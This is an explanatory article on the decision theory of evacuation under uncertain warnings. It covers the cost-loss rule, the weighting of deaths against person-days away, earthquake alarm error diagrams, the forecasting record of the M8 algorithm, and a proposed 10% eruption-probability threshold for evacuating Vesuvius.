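# Evacuating on uncertain warnings: weighing deaths against days lost

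## The decision, its two costs and the probability at which leaving pays

Evacuation means moving people out of a place that a disaster threatens. Governments order it and households choose it ahead of volcanic eruptions, hurricanes, floods, earthquakes and occasionally war, usually on the basis of a warning that may be wrong. If people stay and the disaster comes, some of them die, but if they leave and nothing happens, they lose days or weeks of work, school and ordinary life. A warning or evacuation that no disaster follows is called a false alarm, and a disaster that strikes when neither is in force is called a missed event.

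Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, counts evacuating a densely populated area around a volcano among the hardest decisions in natural hazards. Moving that many people is expensive, but the losses may be far worse if officials order the evacuation too late or not at all. Decision theory puts a number on each consequence, weights it by its probability and picks the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the average over many repetitions of the same situation. Applied to evacuation, this method gives a probability of disaster above which leaving is the better choice. It also implies that some people do best to ignore a fairly good warning system, and that others should leave without waiting for its warning.

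### The cost-loss rule

In weather forecasting, the standard version of this problem is the cost-loss model. A person can pay C for protection against an event, or go without protection and lose L if the event occurs.

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | L | 0 |

Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. Going without it costs L if the event happens, which has probability p, and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is pL. Protection is cheaper on average when pL exceeds C, which means when p exceeds C/L, the cost-loss ratio. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, it is cheaper once the chance of the event passes 10%. If C is larger than L, protection costs more than it saves even when the event is certain.

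The model is about a century old. In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks traces its modern form to papers by Thompson and by Gringorten in 1950, and finds a similar structure in work by Ångström and by Bilham in 1922. Allan Murphy and Richard Katz later did much to make it the usual way to value a forecast. In *Quality/Value Relationship for Imperfect Information in the Umbrella Problem*, Katz and Murphy (1987) used the textbook case of deciding whether to carry an umbrella to work out how the value of imperfect information changes as its quality rises. They also edited a book on the subject, *Economic Value of Weather and Climate Forecasts*.

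People tend to act on quite low probabilities because protection often costs much less than the loss. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, collects cost-loss ratios of 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a machine-learning forecasting model, treats ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather generally.

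None of those examples involves deaths, but Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, extend the rule to a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. C is then the cost of the evacuation, and L includes human suffering. They accept that the rule works only if someone can, at least in principle, give that suffering a numerical value.

### Deaths against days

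The simplest way to supply the number is to assign a fixed cost a, the casualty weight, to each death and a fixed cost b, the day cost, to each person-day, meaning one person away from home for one day. In the linear cost model, the total cost is a times the number of deaths plus b times the number of person-days. Two hundred deaths in one night therefore count exactly two hundred times as much as one death, and the fiftieth day in a shelter counts the same as the first.

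Now suppose that N people live in the danger zone, that an evacuation would last d days, and that the disaster has probability p of striking during those days. If it strikes, it kills a fraction F of the people who stay. Leaving costs bNd for certain. Staying costs aFN if the disaster comes, so its expected cost is p × aFN. Leaving has the lower expected cost when

p × aFN > bNd.

N cancels. Dividing both sides by aF leaves p > bd/(aF), and writing w for the ratio a/b gives the threshold probability:

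p* = d/(wF).

This is the cost-loss ratio again, with C = bNd and L = aFN. The weight ratio w is the number of person-days of evacuation that count as equal to one death, and it is the only ethical quantity left in the formula. (The Auckland case covers how to choose it.) Doubling the days away doubles the threshold, while doubling either the fraction killed or the weight on a death halves it. Population size doesn't affect the threshold, because the days lost by leaving and the deaths risked by staying both grow in proportion to it.

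Woo showed that evacuation criteria of this kind can also be expressed as the proportion of evacuees whose lives are saved by leaving. In the present notation that proportion is pF on average, so leaving is worthwhile when pF exceeds d/w. With a week away and w = 7,000, an evacuation is worthwhile if it saves, on average, more than one life per thousand people moved. Officials may find this easier to picture than a probability of eruption.

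p and d must refer to the same period. A 5% risk over the next year does not justify a week away just because 5% exceeds the threshold for a week. If the danger is steady from day to day, p is roughly proportional to d, so the length of the evacuation does not affect the decision. People should then be away on any day when that day's risk exceeds 1/(wF).

The derivation leans on several assumptions, and they are not equally fragile.

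- Everyone leaves. This one is less restrictive than it looks. If only half the people go, the evacuation costs half as many person-days and saves half as many lives, so the threshold stays where it was, provided that the people who stay behind face the same danger as everyone else and lose no days.
- Leaving is safe and there is enough lead time, the time between the decision to evacuate and the moment the disaster would strike. Deaths caused by the move itself, as at Fukushima in 2011, raise the threshold.
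- The costs add up. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* replaces simple addition with penalties for losses that compound and for trust that declines after repeated false alarms, and finds the value of a forecast highly sensitive to what one assumes about compounding.
- Only the average matters. Richardson lists this among the cost-loss model's obvious limitations, since a person who dreads the worst case will want to pay more than the average loss to avoid it.

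Officials mostly do not think in these terms. In *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) reviewed operational warning systems for severe weather, hurricanes, tsunamis and volcanoes. They classed them all as heuristic, meaning that nobody had openly derived the rule from stated probabilities and losses. One of these, a UK Met Office tool, looks up a warning colour in a grid of likelihood and impact. They built an alternative that minimises expected loss and tested both on rainfall in Devon. The Met Office tool issued fewer high-level warnings than their system did for a generic member of the public, so it may suit cautious people badly.

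An evacuation rule implies a weighting of losses even if none is stated. An official whose threshold for ordering a week's evacuation is a 1% risk of a disaster that kills 20% of those who stay has in effect set w at 3,500. A threshold of 10% would set it at 350. Economou and colleagues write that an agency that will not put its losses forward for outside scrutiny is "on shaky ground". The formula shows why, since the agency's decisions imply a value of w whether or not it publishes one, and secrecy only keeps others from challenging that value.

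### A village with a siren

Take a village of 1,000 people who face a 1% chance each week of a disaster that would kill 20% of those who stay. This is a very high risk, about 41% over a year, such as one might expect near a restless volcano. Leaving for a week means losing 7,000 person-days, so p* = 7/(0.2w) = 35/w. With no further information, the villagers should leave if w is above 3,500, which puts p* below 1%, and stay if w is below 3,500.

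The village also has a siren. It sounds before 80% of disasters, and it sounds in 10% of quiet weeks. The villagers need to know how likely a disaster is once they have heard it, and Bayes' rule supplies the answer by combining the siren's record with the base rate, the 1% risk that held before anyone listened. Picture 10,000 such weeks. Disaster strikes in 100 of them, and the siren gives warning of 80. The other 9,900 weeks are quiet, and the siren sounds in 990 of those. That makes 1,070 alerts, 80 of them genuine. As a formula:

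risk after an alert = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.008/0.107, or about 7.5%.

The siren does not sound in the remaining 8,930 weeks. A disaster still occurs in 20 of them, so the risk in a week without a siren is about 0.22%.

More than nine alerts in ten are therefore false, although the siren sounds before four disasters in five. False alarms tend to outnumber correct ones when the event is rare. Robert Matthews, a visiting research fellow at Aston University, made the same calculation for British rain, which falls in about one hour in twelve. When forecasts with 83% accuracy predict a shower, they are more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. Matthews concluded, according to Times Higher Education, that walkers should ignore them and leave the umbrella at home. His arithmetic is right, but the advice doesn't follow. The forecast still raises the chance of rain from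 8% to about 31%, and anyone who minds a soaking much more than carrying an umbrella should take one. A warning is worth obeying if it raises the risk above p*, and the share of false alarms alone cannot settle whether it does.

In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith apply the cost-loss table to the fable, with C as the villagers' cost of running up the hill and L as the loss of the flock. They suggest that the shepherd boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. The tornado studies provide more direct evidence than the fable on whether people keep responding after false alarms.

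### When the siren is worth following

Following the siren means leaving after an alert and staying after silence. This policy is best only if the risk is above p* after an alert and below p* after silence.

An alert raises the risk to 7.5%. If w is less than about 468, the threshold 35/w is higher than that, so the villagers do best never to evacuate, even after an alert (the always-stay policy). Without an alert, the risk falls to 0.22%. If w is greater than about 15,600, the threshold is lower than 0.22%, so they do best to stay away all the time (the always-leave policy). If w is between 468 and 15,600, they do best to leave for the week when the siren sounds and stay when it doesn't.

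Comparing average weekly losses gives the same result. Staying leads to an average of two deaths a week (1% of 200), or 2w person-days. Leaving loses 7,000 person-days a week. Following the siren empties the village in 10.7% of weeks, which loses an average of 749 person-days a week. Missed events still kill an average of 0.4 people a week, which adds 0.4w. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) scores six-hour rain forecasts with the same sum, adding C each time the user acts and L for each event that catches the user unprotected.

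| Weight ratio w | Always stay | Always leave | Follow the siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | **800** | 7,000 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 7,000 | **4,749** |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | **7,000** | 8,749 |

At w = 400, staying does slightly better than following the siren, and at w = 20,000, leaving beats the siren by 1,749 person-days a week. The siren helps most at w = 3,500, where a village without one would have no reason to prefer staying or leaving, since either would lose 7,000 person-days. Following the siren loses 2,149 and a perfect siren would lose 70, so this one achieves 70% of the possible reduction. Richardson gives the general result that a yes/no forecast is worth most to the user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Its value to that user, as a share of a perfect forecast's value, is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which here is 80% minus 10%.

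The linear cost model is somewhat suspect in the upper regime, where the policy is always to leave. A village that keeps to this policy has moved permanently, and its people find new homes and work. A day away therefore burdens them much less in the third year than in the first week. The model counts both days equally, so it probably overestimates the threshold at which leaving permanently is worthwhile.

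The three regimes also appear in real forecasts. In 1884 an American meteorologist named Finley published a series of tornado forecasts. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the full count. Of 2,803 forecasts, 100 were for a tornado, and a tornado followed 28 of them. Another 23 tornadoes followed forecasts of none. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, and a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. That criticism holds only if a missed tornado and a false alarm are equally bad. The risk of a tornado was 1.8% overall, 28% after Finley forecast one and 0.85% after he forecast none. Anyone with a cost-loss ratio between 0.0085 and 0.28 would therefore have done better to follow Finley than to act always or never, and most of the ratios that Richardson and *GenCast* report fall inside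 that range.

### Better and worse alerts

The two limits on w are d/F divided by the risk after an alert and d/F divided by the risk after silence. The further apart those two risks are, the wider the range of w in which the alert is worth following. Changing the village's siren shows the effect of each kind of improvement.

| Siren | Sounds before disasters | Sounds in quiet weeks | Worth following for w between |
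|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 468 and 15,600 |
| Fewer false alarms | 80% | 1% | 78 and 17,200 |
| Fewer missed events | 98% | 10% | 389 and 156,000 |
| Useless | 10% | 10% | no values (both limits are 3,500) |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 35 and infinity |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth lowers the bottom limit a great deal and barely moves the top one, so a village that puts a low weight on deaths relative to days should want a siren that rarely sounds for nothing. Cutting missed events to a tenth mainly raises the top limit, so a village with a high weight should want a siren that rarely misses a disaster. If a siren sounds as often in quiet weeks as before disasters, the risk is 1% whether or not it sounds, so the two limits meet and only the two fixed policies remain. Even a perfect siren is not worth obeying below w = 35, because 35 person-days are lost for each life saved.

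Weather records show the band widening in the same way. Richardson examined yes/no forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than a millimetre of rain in a day. They did not help users with cost-loss ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6, who did better with a fixed policy. Probability forecasts from an ensemble, a set of model runs with slightly different starting conditions, helped a much wider range of users. The band can also shrink as events become more extreme, which is a problem for evacuation, where only the extremes matter. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) found that when a basic model was used to forecast magnetic disturbance around the Earth, the range of useful cost-loss ratios narrowed steadily for stronger disturbances. When the researchers added data on turbulence in the solar wind, the ratio at which the forecast stopped being useful stayed roughly constant.

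All of this assumes that people know how good the siren is. *What is the true value of forecasts?* instead models users who learn from experience whether to trust a forecast. These users benefit less from the forecast than the standard calculation predicts, and the shortfall is largest when the cost-loss ratio and the forecast's skill are both intermediate. Villagers in the middle of the band, with a siren like this one, probably come close to meeting both conditions.

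Someone also has to decide how strong the warning signs must be before the alarm is raised. A lower trigger catches more disasters but produces more false alarms, a trade-off that seismologists plot in an error diagram. Wilks objects to yes/no warnings because whoever sets the trigger is in effect deciding for people whose costs and losses they do not know. Publishing the probability lets people decide for themselves. If the authorities announce a 3% risk for the coming week, a household with w = 500 has a threshold of 7% and should stay, while its neighbours with w = 10,000 have a threshold of 0.35% and should leave.

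## Earthquake alarms: weighing missed events against time under alarm

By the 1990s seismologists had a growing number of algorithms for predicting earthquakes, which could contradict one another. Molchan (1997), in *Earthquake Prediction as a Decision-making Problem*, argued that physics alone cannot settle which to follow, because the right trigger for an alarm depends on how much missed events and time under alarm harm the people who rely on it. Molchan's solution in effect applies the village calculation to a risk that changes from moment to moment.

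### The loss rate

Suppose an authority watches a region for many years, with its alarm either on or off at any moment. It cares about earthquakes above some chosen size, which seismologists call target events and which strike λ times per unit of time on average. Two numbers sum up its record:

- n, the share of target events that strike while the alarm is off
- τ, the share of the time for which the alarm is on.

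Let α be the loss that an alarm prevents when an earthquake strikes, and β the cost of keeping the alarm on for one unit of time. The authority misses λn earthquakes per unit of time, so its average loss per unit of time is

αλn + βτ.

If an alarm means evacuating an area of N people, α = aFN and β = bN per day. For the village with the siren, λ = 0.01 per week, n = 0.2 and τ = 0.107, and the formula gives the same weekly losses as before.

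Now let r be the current earthquake rate, meaning the chance of a target event in the next short interval, given everything known at that moment, divided by the interval's length. Over an interval Δ, keeping the alarm on costs βΔ, and leaving it off costs αrΔ on average. The alarm is therefore cheaper whenever

r > β/α.

Losses add up over time, and in this model a decision in one interval doesn't change the losses in any other. An authority that chooses the option with the smaller loss in each interval therefore has the smallest total. With the evacuation losses substituted, β/α becomes 1/(wF) per day, the daily threshold derived for a steady danger. Molchan credits the linear case to Lindgren and to Ellis, who both published it in 1985. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, extended the rule to many subregions at once, each with its own threshold, which is higher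 where maintaining the alarm causes greater losses.

Under this rule, seismologists estimate r, and whoever bears the losses chooses β/α. But Molchan and Keilis-Borok warn against treating the two jobs as fully separate. Large earthquakes are rare, so a statistical model that fits the whole earthquake record well will mostly reflect aftershocks and clusters. It may have little skill near the threshold, the only place where accuracy affects the decision, and people could mistake its failure there for proof that nobody can predict large earthquakes.

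### The error diagram

The graph has τ, the fraction of time under alarm, on the horizontal axis and n, the fraction of earthquakes missed, on the vertical. Perfect prediction is at the bottom left corner, where both are zero. An authority that switches its alarm on at random for 30% of the time will catch about 30% of earthquakes and miss 70%, so random guessing falls on the diagonal n + τ = 1. The top left end of the diagonal, at n = 1 and τ = 0, is the always-stay policy, which Molchan calls the optimist's strategy because it never declares an alarm. The bottom right end is the always-leave policy, the pessimist's strategy. A strategy above the diagonal is worse than guessing, but switching the alarm on when that strategy would have it off, and off when it would have it on, gives a strategy equally far below the diagonal.

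For a given body of information, the best strategies form a curve that bows below the diagonal. The authority can trace it by putting the most dangerous moments under alarm first, then adding the next most dangerous until the alarm is always on. The curve starts steep, because the first hours under alarm catch many earthquakes, and flattens as the authority adds safer moments. It never rises above a straight line joining two of its points, because the authority could reach any point on that line by choosing at random between the two strategies at each step. Better information moves the curve closer to the corner with no missed earthquakes and no time under alarm.

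Points with the same loss lie on a straight line of slope −β/(αλ). If that line moves towards the corner with its slope fixed, the last point where it touches the curve is the best strategy. At that point, the steepness of the curve multiplied by λ equals the threshold β/α.

The two ends of the curve follow from the same construction. At the optimist's end its steepness is the highest value that r ever takes, divided by λ. At the pessimist's end it is the lowest value of r, divided by λ. Never raising the alarm is therefore best if β/α is at least as high as the highest rate that the information can show, and a permanent alarm is best if β/α is no higher than the lowest. For evacuation, with daily rates, the limits are

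- never leave if w ≤ 1/(F × highest r)
- always leave if w ≥ 1/(F × lowest r).

The village's siren has only two states, so its curve consists of two straight pieces that meet at τ = 0.107 and n = 0.2. The left piece falls by 0.8 over a width of 0.107, a steepness of 7.48. Multiplying that by the base rate of 1% a week gives the risk after an alert, 7.5%. The right piece falls by 0.2 over a width of 0.893, a steepness of 0.224, so the risk after silence is 0.22%. The two slopes therefore give the village's switching points, w = 468 and about 15,600.

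*The occupation of a box as a toy model* (González, Gómez and Pacheco, 2005) studies the stretch of the San Andreas fault at Parkfield in California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934, 1966 and 2004. It represents the build-up of strain as balls thrown at random into a box of 11 cells, with an earthquake when the last cell fills. Each throw stands for about nine months, so in the model the yearly probability of an earthquake, r, is zero for about eight years after the last one and then climbs towards 11%. Because of those eight years, a permanent alarm is never the best policy here. Never raising an alarm is best if β/α is above roughly 11% a year.

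González and colleagues gave n and τ equal weight and found that the best plan was to raise the alarm 14.8 years after each earthquake and keep it on until the next. In the model, the alarm is then on 40.5% of the time and misses 8.5% of earthquakes, for a total of 0.49, compared with 1 for guessing. The plan does somewhat worse on the six recorded intervals, which are the data the researchers used to fit the model. It would have missed the 1934 earthquake and kept the alarm on 42% of the time, for a total of 0.58. After the 2004 earthquake, it would have put Parkfield under alarm from the middle of 2019. Nobody would evacuate a town for an alarm like this, though it might be reasonable for a measure with a tiny β.

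At each moment, the authority is in effect running a statistical test of whether this is an ordinary moment or one just before an earthquake. Molchan and Keilis-Borok show that the current information is r/λ times as likely just before an earthquake as at an ordinary moment. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then implies that, for any fixed τ, raising the alarm when this ratio passes a cutoff gives the fewest misses. The diagram's curve becomes the ROC (relative operating characteristic) curve, a common way to judge yes/no tests, when it is flipped vertically to show the share of earthquakes caught. This match with statistical testing holds only while the loss depends solely on n and τ.

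### Other kinds of loss

The linear loss is a strong assumption. An authority might find that going from 30% to 40% of the time under alarm does far more harm than going from zero to 10%. Molchan and Keilis-Borok proved that a threshold rule is still optimal in such cases, provided that the loss rises with both n and τ and has convex level sets, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable records is also acceptable. The region of acceptable records and the region of achievable ones then bulge towards each other and just touch at the best point. A straight line fits between them there, so the authority can behave as if its loss were linear with the slope of that line.

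In the linear case, β/α fixes the threshold whatever the quality of the science, so the threshold depends only on values. With a curved loss, it depends on where the two regions touch, so better information can move it even if nobody's priorities have changed.

When people can't agree on β/α, Molchan suggests the minimax strategy, which makes the larger of n and τ as small as possible and so usually ends with n = τ. Dividing the linear loss by αλ + β turns it into a weighted average of n and τ. That average is highest when all the weight is on the larger of the two, so the minimax strategy minimizes the worst case over all possible weights.

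This probably doesn't avoid the ethical choice. To reach n = τ, the villagers would have to leave whenever the siren sounds and also in about one silent week in twelve, chosen at random. Both errors would then be about 18%. Leaving at random in silent weeks makes sense only for someone who doesn't mind whether they stay or go in such a week, which means their w is about 15,600. Following the minimax rule therefore amounts to choosing that weight. Molchan noticed that working algorithms tended to be close to n = τ anyway, "though inadvertently". Both errors were 25–30% for the CN algorithm and 33% for M8.

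The time spent moving is a bigger problem for the simple rule. Suppose the risk in the village at w = 3,500, where the threshold is 1% a week, alternates between 1.1% and 0.9%. The rule sends everybody away every other week. Each week away, they lose 7,000 person-days rather than the 7,700 they would lose on average by staying, a gain of 700. But if packing up, travelling and returning takes each of the 1,000 villagers one extra day, the gain becomes a loss of 300, and they would do better to stay either home or away the whole time.

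Today's decision now affects next week's losses, so making the best choice for each week separately may not give the best result over the year. Molchan and Kagan (1992), in *Earthquake Prediction and its Optimization*, reached this result for losses that include the number of alarms, and concluded that the tasks of geophysicists and decision makers then become intertwined. The authority has to solve a Bellman equation, which adds the immediate loss from each option to the expected later losses. To do this, it needs the current r and the probabilities of the warning signs changing from one interval to the next. In 1997 Molchan knew of no study that had estimated those probabilities. Molchan and Keilis-Borok see a penalty for switching as a way to avoid crying wolf, so the penalty could also represent lost public trust.

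Graded alerts are easier to handle if switching between levels causes no loss. If level j causes a loss of βⱼ per unit of time and prevents a loss of αⱼ, the authority picks the level with the lowest βⱼ − αⱼr. There are then several thresholds for r, and some levels may not be worth using at any value of r.

### Alarms on a simulated fault

Real catalogues contain too few large earthquakes to trace a full error curve. Pepke, Carlson and Shaw, in *Prediction of large events on a dynamical model of a fault*, therefore simulated a fault as a row of 8,192 blocks joined by springs and dragged over a rough surface. The blocks stuck and slipped, producing about 114,000 events, of which 1,848 were large. The researchers then tried to predict the large events from the small ones.

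Pepke and colleagues scored each alarm by the share of large events it caught, minus c times τ, minus a penalty for false alarms. In Molchan's terms, c is β/(αλ), the loss from a permanent alarm divided by the loss from having no alarm. Doing nothing scores zero, and a permanent alarm scores 1 − c. They reason that the alarm should stay on all the time as c approaches zero, and that doing nothing scores highest once c is large enough, but they did not simulate these limits. Their runs hold c at 1, where both fixed policies score zero, as they do for the village at w = 3,500.

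Their results do show how far c could move before a fixed policy became the better choice. The first three columns below come from their results. The last follows from the slopes on the error diagram, assuming no penalty for false alarms.

| Alarm based on | Large events caught | Time under alarm | Beats both fixed policies for c between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last large event | 80% | 35% | 0.31 and 2.3 |
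| Rate of change in small events | 90% | 16% | 0.12 and 5.6 |
| Number of small events | 92% | 14% | 0.09 and 6.6 |
| How much of the fault is active | 90% | 5% | 0.11 and 18 |

Each row shows a single trigger setting, and an authority free to adjust the trigger would have a wider band. Even so, the differences between rows are large, mostly at the end of the band where alarm time is weighted most heavily. The alarm based on how much of the fault is active is still worthwhile when alarm time is given eight times the highest weight at which the simple clock is worthwhile.

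Penalizing false alarms can put the clock ahead of the alarm based on the number of small events. Of the alarms based on small events, 48% were false, so with the full penalty that method scores 0.92 − 0.14 − 0.48 = 0.30, and its band shrinks to values of c between about 0.65 and 3.1. The clock can score up to 0.46, because its alarm stays on until the next large event and so never counts as false. Dropping the penalty is not a solution either, because when Pepke and colleagues tried it, the best settings moved towards alarms that switched rapidly on and off over tiny stretches of the fault.

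Large events are probably easier to forecast on the simulated fault than on real ones. The simulated fault has no aftershocks or neighbouring faults, and small events become more frequent before almost every large one. On real faults, small earthquakes sometimes increase before a large one, sometimes die away and sometimes do neither. Pepke and colleagues also found that a trigger performed poorly when tuned on records shorter than one full cycle between large events. Reliable catalogues of real earthquakes cover about 30 years, but a cycle can last hundreds of years.

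### The record of M8

M8, which Keilis-Borok and Vladimir Kossobokov published in 1990, is the best-documented attempt to do this with real earthquakes. It scans large circles for unusual patterns in smaller earthquakes, chiefly a rise in their number, and declares an alarm that typically lasts five years. For earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above, it uses 262 overlapping circles, each with a radius of 668 kilometres, around the Pacific and along the belt from the Alps to the Himalayas. M8 did well on past earthquakes, but Healy and Kossobokov (1992), in *A test to evaluate the earthquake prediction algorithm, M8*, warned that retrospective studies notoriously make a method look better than it is. They set up a test on future earthquakes.

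When alarms can be declared in many places, τ must account for how often earthquakes occur in each. An algorithm that always put its alarms around Japan would catch many earthquakes while covering little of the globe, but this would not show predictive skill. Molchan and Keilis-Borok therefore measure an alarm area by the share of target earthquakes expected there anyway. The quantity 1 − n − τ is then the share of earthquakes predicted beyond chance. The diagram remains a standard test, and *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) also notes that the meaning of its horizontal axis depends on the reference model.

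Helmstetter and Sornette, in *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity*, report that M8 did no better than chance in a preliminary forward test from 1991 to 1995 but performed better in later tests. They put its gain, the share of earthquakes caught divided by τ, at between 3 and 10. Gain is a poor guide because it is often highest for an alarm that is rarely on, and the sum n + τ is harder to inflate. Their own simulated forecasts reached a gain of 21 with alarms on for 1% of the time, which means they missed 79% of the large events.

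| Period | Magnitude | Caught | τ | n + τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–2003 | about 7.5 | 30 of 52 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1985–2003 | about 8 | 9 of 11 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 1985–2009 | 8.0 to 8.5 | 12 of 20 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 1992–2009 | 8.0 to 8.5 | 10 of 18 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The upper two rows come from Molchan and Keilis-Borok. The lower two come from Molchan and Romashkova (*Earthquake prediction analysis*, 2010), who deliberately used a cautious, high estimate of τ. They conclude that from 1992 to 2009, when M8 ran in real time, it predicted about 20% of the earthquakes beyond what chance would give. Guessing would do as well about 3.7% of the time, or 6.4% with the cautious estimate. One more earthquake would have changed the 6.4% to 3.8% if M8 had predicted it, or to 9.4% if it had not.

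The dispute is mainly about τ. Marzocchi, Sandri and Boschi (2003), in *On the validation of earthquake-forecasting models*, judged that the published capability of M8 and CN was "very likely significantly overestimated". According to Molchan and Romashkova, the objection was that M8's developers had made τ too low by using small earthquakes to work out where to expect large ones. Molchan and Romashkova recalculated τ both ways and got 36.2% using earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above, and 36.3% using those of at least 7.5. That answers the objection fairly well for M8's actual alarms, although by their own standard the 238 larger earthquakes are too few for a firm estimate. Both researchers work at the Moscow institute that runs the M8 test.

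Deciding which earthquakes count seems the more serious difficulty. An earthquake's catalogue magnitude is uncertain by about 0.3, yet the cutoff is exactly 8.0. The tally excludes the magnitude 9.0 Sumatra earthquake of 2004 because later analysis placed it outside the class that M8 was built to predict. Of the 23 earthquakes between magnitude 8.0 and 8.7 that Molchan and Romashkova list, M8 predicted all seven up to June 2000 and six of the 16 after that.

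Molchan and Romashkova accept that it is hard to find a user for an alarm 1,300 kilometres across, and the evacuation formula supports this view. Eighteen earthquakes occurred in 18 years over an area equal to about 65 separate circles, so an average circle has roughly a 1.5% chance of an earthquake each year. The alarms contain 56% of earthquakes, compared with 35% expected by chance, which raises the yearly chance to about 2.4% for a circle under alarm. Suppose that such an earthquake kills one person in a thousand across the circle, or 10,000 out of ten million. Evacuation is then justified only if w exceeds about 15 million, which means accepting some 40,000 person-years away from home to prevent one death.

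## Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei: a probability threshold set before the crisis

The evacuation formula suits volcanoes better than earthquakes. People know roughly where an eruption will happen, so officials can clear a small area where the chance of dying is high, instead of a circle 1,300 kilometres across. Warner Marzocchi, of Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), and Gordon Woo, of the firm Risk Management Solutions, proposed a threshold for Vesuvius in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007). Their *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (2009) extended the method to slow evacuations, to the timing of the order and to Campi Flegrei, a caldera (a broad hollow left by large eruptions) on the other side of Naples.

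### From euros to a 10% threshold

Suppose that officials evacuate N people. Three quantities then fix the threshold:

- R, the average economic loss to each evacuee
- V, the sum that the authorities are willing to pay to save one life
- E, the share of the people at risk who would owe their lives to the evacuation if the eruption came.

The evacuation costs C = NR. If the volcano erupts, it saves EN lives, so the loss it prevents is L = ENV. Woo divided one by the other to get the cost-loss ratio, which is the threshold probability:

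C/L = NR/(ENV) = (R/V)/E.

Marzocchi and Woo measured R by lost output. Italy's output per person was then about 32,000 euros a year, so three months away would cost about 8,000 euros per person. They put V at 800,000 euros or more, which makes R/V about 0.01. The main cause of death at Vesuvius would be a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas, ash and rock. Computer simulations suggested that a single flow would cover 10–20% of the surrounding area, and Marzocchi and Woo took E as 0.1. The threshold is then 0.01/0.1, or 10%.

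This is the formula p* = d/(wF) in other units, with E in place of F. The casualty weight a is 800,000 euros, and the day cost b is 8,000 euros spread over 90 days, or about 89 euros. Their ratio w is about 9,000 person-days, so one death counts as much as 25 years of evacuation. The euros cancel, because Marzocchi and Woo's V is about 25 times a year's output per person and their R is the output lost while people are away. (The Auckland case looks at other ways to value a life.)

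The 10% threshold assumes that people stay away for three months. If scientists could tell within two weeks whether the danger had passed, the threshold would fall to 14/(9,000 × 0.1), or about 1.6%. How soon people can safely return therefore affects the threshold as much as the value placed on their lives, and volcanologists may find the return date harder to estimate.

Lost output is only part of the cost. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Campi Flegrei, with the escape plan the 76,000 inhabitants of Pozzuoli welcomed* puts planned public spending at 65 euros a day per evacuee. Adding all of it to the 89 euros of lost output would raise the threshold to about 17%, though some of this money would replace what evacuees normally spend on food and housing. Marzocchi and Woo argue that food rations or living allowances reduce the cost to evacuees and so lower the threshold. That holds for a household deciding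 whether to leave, but it seems wrong for the country as a whole, since taxpayers pay for the support.

### An offer of 30,000 euros to leave Vesuvius

Marzocchi and Woo inferred V from VesuVia, a relocation scheme in which the authorities offered families 30,000 euros to move out of the red zone, the area that officials would evacuate before an eruption. For an average family of 3.5 people, that is about 8,600 euros per person.

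Marzocchi and Woo then estimated how much risk each person would escape by moving. Vesuvius had three eruptions big enough to produce deadly flows in the last 2,000 years, in 79, 472 and 1631, which gives a yearly probability of about 0.15%. Over the 40 years an average resident has left to live, this adds up to 6%. If a flow hits 15% of the area, the chance of dying in one is about 0.9%, which they rounded to 1%. Paying 8,600 euros to remove a 1% risk of death implies a value of 860,000 euros per life, and they rounded that down to 800,000 as a reasonable minimum.

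The grant per person happens to be close to the cost of evacuating someone for three months, so the argument doesn't need V. If the state will pay about three months' output to spare someone a 1% risk of death, then a three-month evacuation is worthwhile whenever it spares people a risk greater than 1%.

This inference is rather fragile, because the 1% risk applies only if residents have not been evacuated when the flow arrives. If the authorities instead expected an evacuation to save four in five of those who would otherwise die, moving a family away in advance would remove only a 0.2% risk per person. The offer would then imply a V of 4.3 million euros, and the threshold would fall to about 2%.

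Grants can also serve purposes largely unrelated to the value of a life. In November 2026 the Italian government issued a decree on Campi Flegrei, where earthquakes have forced families from their homes. *Bradisismo, pubblicato il Decreto Campi Flegrei* (Montagna, 2026) reports that the decree funds voluntary relocation, but also offers up to 30,000 euros per home to repair light damage so that families can move back in. Because the repair grants help people return to a hazardous area, they don't measure how much the state values its citizens' lives. The VesuVia offer is better evidence because its stated aim was to reduce the risk, but it still shows only how much officials were willing to spend under one scheme.

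### Slow evacuations and people who stay

An evacuation saves only the people who get out in time. Marzocchi and Woo write U for the average share of people still in the zone when the eruption begins, which gives

E = (1 − U) × F.

They expect both U and F to lie between 0.1 and 0.2. E is then between 0.08 and 0.18, and the threshold between 12.5% and 5.6%. If half the population were still there, with F at 0.15, the threshold would be about 13%.

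U depends on the lead time, which depends on how quickly the eruption probability rises after it crosses the threshold. Marzocchi and Woo describe three paths: a gradual rise, a rise in steps as instruments detect magma and then its movement, and a sudden jump in the last few days. The sudden jump is typical of volcanoes with an open conduit, but Vesuvius has a closed one, so a slower build-up is more likely. U is the average over these paths, weighted by how likely each one is.

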